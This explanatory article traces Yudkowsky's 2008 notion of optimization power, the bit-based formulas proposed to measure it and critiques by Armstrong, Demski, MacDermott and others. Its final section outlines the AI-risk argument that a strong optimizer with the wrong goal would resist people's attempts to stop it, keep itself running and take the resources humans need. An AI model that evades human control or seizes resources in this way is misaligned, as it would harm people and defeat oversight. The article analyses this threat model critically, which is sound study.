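# Optimization power: the 2008 idea of steering the future into small targets, and what research on goal-directed AI made of it

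## The 2008 idea and the concepts it rests on

Optimization power is a measure of how strongly a process steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the blog. Yudkowsky described a powerful optimizer as one that hits small targets, meaning that it brings about one of the few possible outcomes that rank near the top. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI adopted this image, and researchers have since tried to define optimization, agency and goals more exactly. Much of their disagreement is about what hitting a small target shows about a system. The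 system might have a goal and search for ways to reach it, or its designers might have done the searching. A goal that explains the system's behaviour today may also fail to explain it once circumstances change.

Yudkowsky sketched the idea in June 2008, in a post now titled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, and gave a fuller statement on 13 September in *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In late October he published *Measuring Optimization Power*, on how to quantify it, and a day later *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, whose title is his definition of intelligence. "Cross-domain" means that the ability carries over from one kind of problem to another. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither could work out how to build the other's structure, while humans make a very wide range of things that evolution never prepared them to make.

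### The trouble with the word "intelligence"

Yudkowsky had wanted a substitute for the word "intelligence" for years. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what a benevolent AI ought to aim at, warned that "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained that the word makes readers picture a professor with an IQ of 160, so they think about differences between people and forget the far larger gap between people and mice. They also imagine a machine's mind by drawing on their own.

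He could cite an experiment for that second worry. Barrett and Keil (1996) gave some people stories about God, and gave others the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole Earth. The first group said that God could be in many places at once, yet when they retold the stories they put God in one place, doing one thing at a time. The second group humanized Uncomp too, though less. The experiment is evidence about readers, not machines. It also gives some reason to doubt that new vocabulary will stop people from humanizing, since the first group did so despite their stated beliefs.

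Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he reached the general concept through a science-fiction story he never finished. The story involved something like an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary physical effect that, without any thinking, restricts which outcomes can happen. He already had human intelligence and natural selection in mind as two contrasting cases. The Outcome Pump gave him a third, and he could describe what all three do without referring to wanting, choosing or understanding, since each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

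That suited arguments about AI, where disputes over whether a machine "really" thinks can go on for ever. In *Optimization* Yudkowsky imagined a program that breaks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity. It would kill its critics even if they insisted it was merely mechanical. A program with little power to steer the future can do neither much harm nor much good. He concluded that the concept of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing AI that could harm or benefit people on a global scale. "Sufficient" is a bit strong, because the result also depends on which outcomes the process favours. Yudkowsky made that point himself in the same post, writing that powerful optimizers need not rank outcomes the same way and that some would steer towards futures that are not good. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page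 on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, similarly says that two minds that steer very well may head for quite different outcomes, even though two that predict the world very well will tend to agree in their predictions.

Intelligence can then be defined as optimization power divided by the resources used. A reader objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes stupider. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses optimization power, but that his intelligence is how efficiently he uses whatever time, computation, senses and limbs he has. By this standard natural selection is powerful and very stupid, because it produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but needed millions of species and billions of years of trial and error to do so. To avoid human-centred notions of intelligence, Muehlhauser (2012) adopted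 the same definition in a book chapter on the prospect of machines that surpass humans.

### A car and a chess computer

A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and nearly every way of arranging them gives something that is not a car. If someone drew a random arrangement every Planck interval, the shortest time physicists find meaningful, it would take many times the age of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. Most arrangements that do run as vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. For example, scrambling the parts of the air conditioner gives thousands of arrangements that are still recognizably Corollas but have no working air conditioning. The Corolla is far from optimal, since some arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical, but its designers had to hit a tiny target among the possible arrangements to get a working car at all.

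In this example, the driver does the steering, and the car is the product of an optimization process. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treated such products as strong evidence that an optimizer had been at work. He anticipated the objection that this is the creationist's argument from design. Creationists are right that shaken atoms will not fall together into a rabbit, but they overlook natural selection, which keeps useful mutations and accumulates them.

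The other example is of an optimizer at work: Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An opponent can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win, but has much less chance of predicting its moves or the final position. Billiards is the opposite case, because predicting where the balls will stop normally requires following the collisions along the way. Yudkowsky proposed that it is useful to call a process "optimizing" when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state.

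*Belief in Intelligence* explains how believing that someone is skilled affects one's predictions. A weak chess player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to her, and she would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Her belief that Kasparov is better than the other grandmaster therefore doesn't change her predictions of single moves. It affects how much probability she gives to the large class of final positions in which Kasparov wins. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but she expects to arrive, and she would expect the same if the friend's house were in another district.

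In the comments under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that there is no point in describing a system as having a goal if its chain of causes would miss its destination after any disturbance along the way. Hitting a small target once was therefore not enough for him.

### Rankings, probabilities and bits

The 2008 posts use a few mathematical concepts. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. For example, it might place a working Corolla above a Corolla with a scrambled air conditioner, and both above a heap of parts. A *utility function* also represents how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying at home, and she can swap a guaranteed trip to Paris for a coin toss between Rome and home. If her utilities are 10 for Rome, 9 for Paris and 0 for home, she keeps Paris, because the toss is worth only 5 on average.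 If Paris has a utility of 2, she takes the toss, even though her ranking of the three outcomes is the same.

*How Not to be Stupid*, a LessWrong post about preferences, points out that any strictly increasing function turns one valid numbering of a ranking into another. Utilities allow fewer changes, but they also have no natural zero or unit. As Yudkowsky wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the same utility function. So saying that one mind achieves 80 units of utility and another 40 means little. Measuring how rare equally good outcomes are avoids this problem and requires only a ranking. Judging a plan with uncertain results, though, requires utilities. A system with circular preferences has no ranking at all. Yudkowsky's example was a gene variant A that displaces B, while B displaces C and C displaces A; he would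 not call this optimization.

A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. For a fair die, each face gets one sixth. The most important distribution here is the *baseline distribution*, the probabilities of outcomes if no optimizer were at work. As the baseline for the Corolla, Yudkowsky in effect treated every arrangement of its atoms as equally likely.

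Yudkowsky expressed optimization power in *bits*, which count halvings of probability and are easier to work with when probabilities are this small. A one-in-eight chance is three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes 3 the base-two logarithm of 8. One in a million is about twenty bits. The bits of independent events add up, so two independent one-in-eight events have a joint chance of one in 64, or six bits.

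*Entropy* is the average uncertainty in a distribution, also measured in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. Yudkowsky's example was a switch that decides whether the world survives, and whose position nobody knows. Forcing it to "survive" removes one bit of entropy from the switch. The second law of thermodynamics requires the bit to go elsewhere, perhaps into a stray photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Disorder has gone down as measured against what people care about, though total physical entropy has not.

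The last of these notions is *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which measures how far one distribution is from another. Its formula is Σ p log₂(p/q), with p from the first distribution and q from the second. If a coin lands heads three times in four but a gambler believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.19 bits per toss. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.21, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense. Yudkowsky's definition did not use KL divergence, but an anonymous reader brought it up in the comments under *Optimization* as a way to handle spaces where some outcomes should weigh more than others.

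### Goals as a tool of prediction

Hanson pointed out in the same comments that without limits on which preferences count as plausible, one can explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preference. If thirty coin tosses produce a jumbled sequence, for example, someone can claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answered that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what happens, or allow predictions before the fact. A "want" that merely lists the thirty tosses doesn't shorten the description. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that there must be no better description that does without goals. If a coin always lands heads, one can just report that, without saying the coin wants to land heads.

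Yudkowsky called this a criterion for taking "the intentional stance", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he did not name in the post. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system: from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires that it would make sense for it to have. His main example in the 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" was a chess-playing computer. Yudkowsky described his criterion as epistemic, meaning that it depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention goals. Dennett had taken a different view of much the same case in his essay "True Believers" (1981), arguing that Martians who predicted people by physics alone would miss patterns that are really there. If Yudkowsky is right, successfully attributing a goal to a system depends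 partly on the observer's limits and does not reveal what goes on inside the system.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that there is nothing remarkable about knowing the result without knowing the actions, because this is true of every control system. If a room thermostat is set to 20°C, he wrote, you can predict the temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He also denied that a thermostat optimizes anything. Yudkowsky's criteria could be interpreted to exclude the thermostat too, since its mechanism is simple enough to explain without mentioning goals. But then the thermostat differs from Kasparov largely because people understand how the thermostat works.

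### Earlier definitions

The thermostat belongs to an older tradition. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They argued that purpose was a respectable scientific notion and tied one important kind of purpose to negative feedback. A homing torpedo, for example, keeps correcting its course according to how far off target it still is. This is very close to steering in Yudkowsky's sense, but it also specifies a mechanism. Yudkowsky did not cite the paper in *Optimization* or in *Measuring Optimization Power*, and it was his reader who brought up control theory.

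Yudkowsky acknowledged precedents within AI. The day after he defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, he published *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which listed the definitions he thought closest to his own from 71 that the researcher Shane Legg had collected. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had described intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined it as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky thought these definitions lacked the measurement in bits.

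He had another reservation about "achieving goals", which he had explained a month earlier in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. A goal is something mental, and people who hear the word imagine an agent with desires. They then ask whether the machine would be wise enough to choose better goals, or would realize that its programmers had meant something else, though none of this makes sense for an Outcome Pump.

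Yet the AI he went on to describe in that post has more parts than an Outcome Pump. It takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions, and it connects the two using a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. He wrote that changing the utility function could make it steer the future anywhere. Natural selection also counts as an optimization process, but it has no such model or utility function, so a conclusion about natural selection does not automatically hold for this kind of AI, or vice versa. A commenter called Roko objected that his own mind did not work that way, and that he had seen no evidence that minds turn into utility maximizers when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximizers either, and that not all minds are good optimizers.

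## How optimization is measured in bits, and where the measure fails

To score an optimizer, one takes all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, adds up their probabilities under the baseline distribution, and converts the total into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x)

Here OP is optimization power, x is the outcome achieved, P gives the baseline probabilities, and y ⪰ x means an outcome y is at least as good as x. If all outcomes are equally likely, the probability that y ⪰ x is the share of outcomes at least as good as x. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he compared the formula to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which nobody can carry out either, but which is the ideal that rougher methods should approximate.

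Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the formula to eight equally likely states in a June 2012 critique. The states, X0 to X7, have utilities from 0 to 7. An optimizer that brings about X7 scores 3 bits, because only one state in eight is at least as good. Bringing about X6 scores 2 bits, because two of the eight states (X6 and X7) are at least as good. X4 scores 1 bit, and X0 scores 0 because every state is at least as good.

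A score of zero means that the worst outcome happened, not that no optimization took place. From best to worst, the eight states score 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits, so a random draw averages about 1.09. As the number of equally likely states grows, the average rises towards 1.44. To make zero represent chance, one has to subtract this average. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by the AI researcher Matt MacDermott and co-authors, makes a similar correction to a different measure by subtracting the score of random guessing.

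Without an optimizer, a process scores k bits or more with a probability of at most one in 2ᵏ. Yudkowsky concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter replied that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values, which also give the chance of a result "at least this extreme". Suppose every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the evidence, one has to compare the probability of this particular result if an optimizer is present with its probability if none is.

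The measure also rewards luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores 23 bits, though buying the ticket was a bad bet. A reader of Armstrong's critique therefore suggested scoring a process by its worst result across a set of starting states. The measure would then describe a reliable tendency rather than a single outcome.

Armstrong noted that scores from independent tasks add up, as the bits of independent events do. This is only true if "at least as good" means at least as good in both tasks. Suppose the tasks are two copies of the eight-state example, the optimizer reaches X6 in one and X7 in the other, and its overall utility is the sum of the two utilities, 13. Three of the 64 combinations have a sum of at least 13, because swapping X6 and X7 gives the same sum. The joint score is then 4.4 bits, while adding the separate scores of 2 and 3 would give 5.

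### Cost, and the step from power to intelligence

The formula has no term for time, computation or the number of attempts. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion that Armstrong had opened a few weeks before his critique, one participant complained that the formula therefore gives full marks to exhaustive search, a "brain-dead algorithm" that checks every option and picks the best. Armstrong answered that time limits count indirectly, because the formula scores what the system achieves. If someone is going to smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and exhaustive search would take longer, the AI achieves nothing and scores zero. The participant replied that exhaustive search would then score differently with ten minutes than with ten years. Armstrong agreed, because in his view the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power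 supply, and not to an algorithm by itself.

Another participant pointed out that two equally improbable successes can differ enormously in difficulty. To find the number that must be added to x to get z, a program only has to subtract. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case of the satisfiability problem, which is to find values of "true" and "false" that make a logical formula true. If each problem has one right answer among 2²⁰ candidates, a program that solves either one scores 20 bits.

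Yudkowsky faced a similar objection in 2008 from a reader who thought that finding the highest of many peaks takes more power than climbing a single hill. He replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, since difficulty depends on who is searching. He added that a program could now play provably correct checkers, so playing checkers seemed to require no optimization power. Another reader protested, and was right by the formula, because winning positions are as rare among randomly played games as they were before the program existed. Yudkowsky had in effect replaced the baseline of random moves with one in which easily computed solutions are already likely.

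According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, people use this other baseline when they judge how impressive a solution is. They give no credit for what they would find without effort, so an AI that misses the obvious solution looks stupid to them even if it does far better than chance. They also count Deep Blue as a single achievement of its programmers, while the formula gives the machine a new score for each game. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the system or its makers searched for the result. A well-known objection of this kind, discussed in a later section, is that a bottle cap holds water in a bottle without searching for anything.

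Yudkowsky defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Armstrong remarked that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, which he thought acceptable in a measure of actual power. The king also uses far more resources, so the peasant can still score higher on intelligence by Yudkowsky's definition.

Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing makes little sense. He suggested what economists call a production function, which describes how output changes with each input, and said the hard part would be deciding which inputs or features count as intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that economists can let the market value inputs and outputs, but an AI has to value them itself. It may also find a route to its goal that skips the intermediate products economists measure, or even does away with money.

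Random search supports Hanson's point. Keeping the best of a thousand random options from a very large space scores about 10.8 bits on average, and keeping the best of a million scores about 20.8. The score per try falls by a factor of about 500, so the same method seems 500 times less intelligent just because it ran for longer. This happens because bits are logarithmic but tries, seconds and joules are not. Another commenter compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader on a thousandth of the resources. The phone would probably rate as more intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, but most people would choose the supercomputer.

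It is also unclear which resources to divide by. A comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else the agent wants. What counts as a resource then depends on the agent's ultimate goal, and it makes no sense to ask how efficiently the agent pursues that goal itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a test of how AI systems cope with unfamiliar game-like environments, independently arrived at a similar definition of intelligence. It lists data, time, computation and risk as possible resources, but chooses to count only the actions a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over all the private environments. This makes humans and machines comparable but ignores how much computation goes into each action.

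### The size of the outcome space

A program asked to print the smallest non-negative whole number should print 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, this is the best of ten billion outcomes and scores 33 bits. On a twenty-digit printer it scores 66 bits, though the task is no harder. Armstrong took the idea for this example from a commenter, Tim Tyler, who had asked for the smallest prime number larger than a million. The answer, 1,000,003, scores about 30 bits if the search stops at a billion and about 40 if it stops at a trillion.

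One reply is that the measure still works for comparing optimizers on the same problem. A program that prints 9 scores 3.3 bits less than one that prints 0, whichever printer they use, because the additional outcomes are all worse and raise both scores by the same amount. This doesn't help compare optimizers on different problems, such as a chess program and a car designer.

Adding better outcomes can reduce the score to zero. One commenter imagined a search space with one item for every whole number, where higher numbers are better. Whatever the searcher finds, finitely many items are worse and infinitely many are better, so simple counting always gives a score of zero.

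Both problems come from counting outcomes instead of weighting them by how likely they are. A commenter on MacDermott's later work mocked counting by listing one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and "a zillion" in which they break. By that count, anything that leaves the laws intact looks like a superb optimizer. Weighting by probability gives impossible outcomes no weight. Yudkowsky's formula allows this because he defined the score relative to "unoptimized probabilities", but the score then depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline.

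### The world without the optimizer

Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asked what "in the absence of" an optimizer means. The matter that makes up the optimizer could be missing, or present but inactive, or the optimizer might never have existed. These options are much easier to picture for an AI in a box than for natural selection or a forest fire, which Altair also regarded as an optimizer because it reliably turns forests into burnt forests.

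A commenter proposed using a baseline in which random noise replaces the optimizer's output. If an AI affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, for example, the baseline would treat all 2^(10⁹) possible signals per second as equally likely. This keeps intelligence separate from physical strength. Paralysis does not lower a woman's score, because no signal from her brain would have moved her arm anyway. Another commenter liked the idea but noted that her score would change if the damage were in her brain rather than in her nerves or muscles.

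Altair also objected that forest fires and car factories have no clear output channel, and that random output is often destructive. A car with random signals going to its controls jerks about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. Measured against the jerking car, even a mediocre driver is a strong optimizer. The commenter replied that blind fiddling with the controls is exactly what zero intelligence looks like in a machine that someone else has built to be powerful. Both baselines are reasonable, but the random one measures how much better the driver is than noise, while the driverless one measures how much difference it makes that anyone is driving.

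Armstrong had also found a logical problem with the baseline. A complete state of the world includes whether the optimizer exists. So the eight states in his example, which are equally likely without an optimizer, are strictly speaking not the states the optimizer chooses among. And if it always brings about X6, the other seven states with the optimizer in them are impossible. To say that it picked X6 out of eight, one has to match worlds that contain the optimizer with worlds that don't by ignoring some of their differences, and Armstrong could not say which ones.

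The numbers depend heavily on these decisions. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and an observer thinks the room would have had a one-in-2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits. If the observer had put the chance at one in a million, the same work would score about 20 bits, and at zero the score would be infinite. Some critics go too far in concluding that the measure describes the observer's state of mind, and that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Learning how the robot works need not change what one expects of a room without a robot. One can even run the experiment by setting up the same messy room several times with and without the robot, though nobody can do that with natural selection.

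In 2023 Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, made a more basic criticism using Yudkowsky's story of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor doesn't believe the natural baseline, in which the friend turns at random at each junction, because she expects to arrive whichever way the friend turns. To get that baseline, she has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else she knows about cars and streets, so she must already have distinguished the agent from its surroundings. Demski concluded that the measure can check an agent one has already located, but can't locate one. If he is right, a high score alone can't settle whether anything in a system deserves to be called an agent.

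Demski proposed a test based on the observer's honest beliefs. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for some goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal. The test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits, but it allows some comparisons. If Alice would still follow Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would drop Bob's after learning Carol's, she thinks Carol is the better optimizer. The drawback is that the result depends on what Alice knows.

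### Uncertain outcomes

The formula scores a single outcome, but most decisions could lead to several. Armstrong considered an optimizer with an equal chance of reaching X7, worth 3 bits, and X4, worth 1 bit. Its score can't be calculated as if bits of optimization behaved like entropy. That method would average the two scores and add one bit for the uncertainty, giving 3 bits. Reaching X7 with certainty also scores 3 bits, but it is better than a gamble that ends in X4 half the time.

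Simple averaging gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as reaching X6 with certainty. Armstrong then raised the utility of X7 from 7 to ten trillion. This makes the gamble vastly better than X6, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of the eight states has not changed. If the utility of X6 also rises, to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes vastly better than the gamble, but the scores stay the same.

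He also tried treating every possible gamble over the eight states as a separate outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, and a guaranteed X7 is a single point among them, so it has a probability of zero and an infinite score. A reader did not see this as a problem, since nobody achieves anything with complete certainty, and suggested scoring a gamble by the share of all gambles with at least as much expected utility. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2008. If one knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, one can ask how rarely a random plan would have an expected utility as high as the chosen plan's. This deals with uncertainty, but it requires a baseline over plans and a full utility function, so "only a ranking" is no longer enough.

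*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes the same point with two agents. One has an equal chance of reaching the best state and the third-best. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and otherwise the fourth-best. A ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better. If ranks are converted to bits, with eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. But the first agent's lead depends on how many states there are at each level, and the agents' own values might favour the second. According to the post, comparing agents by their average bits also treats bits as a reward to maximize, which brings back the numerical values that the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

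Altair wanted to use expected utility directly. He pointed out that two optimizers might reach equally good outcomes and have equal scores, even though one had missed a small chance of something enormously better. He wanted a measure of power at each moment that is positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant power to mean exponential growth in expected utility, because he expected optimizers to improve themselves with increasing returns. He tentatively defined power as the rate of change of expected utility divided by the absolute value of expected utility.

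This measure depends on where zero is set. A rise in expected utility from 10 to 11 counts as 10 percent. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the same improvement then runs from 100 to 101 and counts as 1 percent. Altair was aware of this and suggested that optimizers might have a natural zero, the point at which they have no resources left and can't do anything. A commenter proposed a simpler solution, which was to subtract the average expected utility of all the agent's options from that of its choice and divide the difference by the standard deviation across those options. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the result.

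### Six requirements and their consequence

In 2023 MacDermott and his co-authors asked whether optimization could have a theory like Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague concept into a quantity with a unit. They wanted a measure in bits that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another.

MacDermott and his co-authors first considered replacing the share of baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of baseline expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits. They rejected the idea because of this sensitivity, though they described the effect as an arbitrarily low score. By their formula, the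 score instead approaches Yudkowsky's figure for the best of three outcomes as the fourth outcome's utility falls. Either way, an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

They then wrote down what a good measure should do. It compares the baseline distribution p with the distribution q that results from an action, given a utility function u. The six formal requirements were:

1. Small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
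2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. If the action doesn't change expected utility, the score is zero.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility always has the higher score.
6. The score of a gamble between two distributions is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

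A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not be expected utility under another name.

The six formal requirements lead to just that. By the sixth, the score of an action must be an average over outcomes, so there is some number v(x) for each outcome x, and the score is the expected value of v under q. By the fifth, ranking actions by expected v must give the same order as ranking them by expected u. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states that two utility functions which rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and their zero point. So v is u multiplied by some positive number c, plus a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, because the baseline itself has to score zero. What remains is

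OP = c × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

The second and third requirements only restrict c, which must halve if all the utilities double and stay the same if they all shift by the same amount. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. The commenter's 2012 proposal has this form, with the standard deviation as the unit. MacDermott and his co-authors thought it possible but unlikely that an ingenious choice of c, depending on both p and u, would produce something interesting. They also observed that John Wentworth's code-length version, which a later section explains, counts units of utility as bits, so doubling every utility doubles the score.

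Yudkowsky's formula, averaged over an action's possible results, meets the second, third and sixth requirements and violates the others. It violates the first because of ties. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, achieving 4 scores 1.58 bits. If the middle utility rises from 3 to 3.999, the score stays at 1.58, but when that utility reaches 4, the score drops to 0.58 because two outcomes are now equally good.

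The violation of the fifth requirement is more serious. With the same three outcomes, suppose one action guarantees a utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another action is a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 4, which score 0 and 1.58 bits, so its average score is 0.79 bits. Doing nothing, the baseline, scores 0.72 bits. The formula therefore ranks the coin flip first, doing nothing second and the safe action last. Their expected utilities are in the reverse order, at 2 for the coin flip, 2.33 for doing nothing and 3 for the safe action.

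Not everyone thought the fourth and fifth requirements were reasonable. One commenter gave the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it takes more optimization power under the fifth requirement, even though getting away with the robbery is surely harder. MacDermott's side replied that one might want to give credit only for useful achievements. The disagreement is over whether the measure should track how difficult a result is to achieve or how desirable it is.

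Altair, who had by then changed his mind about utilities, defended Yudkowsky's measure in another way. He now argued that optimization just means that a system moves up a ranking, as in natural selection or when a training algorithm lowers a model's error. Utilities are needed only for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results. If he is right, the coin-flip example shows that Yudkowsky's formula is a poor guide to how well an agent chooses, but doesn't refute it as a measure of optimization. Many arguments about powerful AI are about such agents.

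### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested dropping the sixth requirement and keeping the other five. He starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. MacDermott and his co-authors used the KL divergence from the baseline to the new distribution as this measure. The optimization power of an action is then the smallest disturbance that could have achieved at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count.

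To score the action that guarantees a utility of 3, one finds the distribution closest to the baseline with an expected utility of at least 3. It gives the outcomes 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, where the baseline gave each of them 1/3. The score is the divergence between the two distributions, 0.14 bits. The coin flip lowers expected utility, so its score is negative, with a size equal to the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the baseline's 2.33. Changing the coin's odds from 6:6 to 5:7 in favour of the better outcome is enough. This change measures 0.02 bits, so the coin flip scores −0.02 bits.

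| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's formula | Garrabrant's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 4 | 4 | 1.58 bits | infinite |
| Certain 3 | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Baseline (random draw) | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flip between 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

The order is now right, and zero means no change. But a gamble's score is no longer the average of the scores of the actions it chooses between. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Doing nothing scores zero, and an action that guarantees the good outcome scores infinity, because no other distribution is as good and the KL divergence from the baseline to a certainty is infinite. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and taking that action has a 75 percent chance of the good outcome. The average of the two scores is infinite, but Garrabrant's measure gives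 the gamble 0.21 bits.

In Shannon's theory, each outcome carries a certain amount of information, and entropy is the average. Garrabrant's measure has an equivalent of entropy but none of information, so it can score a distribution of results but not single outcomes within it. The infinite score for a guaranteed best outcome is less of a problem, since it depends on the direction of the divergence. Swapping the two distributions would give a guaranteed 4 a score of 1.58 bits, as in Yudkowsky's formula. Garrabrant's proposal also still needs a baseline, so Demski's criticism applies to it too, and like Yudkowsky's formula, it doesn't account for the resources used.

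*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) had already raised that last omission. It sought a definition for reasoning about the pace of AI development, and expressed surprise that none of the discussion mentioned computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Armstrong replied that optimization power was a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

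Some recent work uses the vocabulary without trying to measure anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky for the claim that human values are fragile, but it uses "optimizing power" differently from him, for a number k that is an input to a mathematical model of an optimizer. At k = 0, the baseline distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the optimizer's target never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states where the target is highest and the expected value approaches the maximum.

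One process that fits this description multiplies the baseline probability of each state by e to the power of k times its value, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the values 0, 3 and 4 and k = 1, the probabilities become about 1, 27 and 72 percent. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling k. Another process puts all the probability on the best state as soon as k is above zero. So two optimizers with k = 1 may differ greatly in strength, and we can't work out k from how rare an outcome is. This doesn't matter for the theorems of Cross and colleagues, because they are about what happens to human values as k goes to infinity.

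## How the powerful optimizer became an argument about AI danger

The 2008 posts already raised the worry about what happens to people when a machine optimizes hard for something they don't value. The argument that Yudkowsky and others built on it has four steps:

1. A strong enough optimizer gets what it aims for, or something close to it, even if people try to stop it.
2. Most of the targets it could have leave out much of what people value.
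3. Almost any target is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation and controls more energy, matter and computing power.
4. A strong optimizer with the wrong target will therefore take what people need to live. It makes no difference what the machine consists of or whether it "really" thinks.

The argument uses optimization power only to claim that a strong optimizer gets what it aims for, and the 2008 formula doesn't fully support even that claim. The formula measures a result a system has already achieved, while the argument is about what the system would achieve in new circumstances and against opposition. Deep Blue, for example, hit tiny targets in chess but couldn't have hit any outside chess. So the argument also assumes that the system's ability carries over to new problems and that the system keeps the same target when it faces them.

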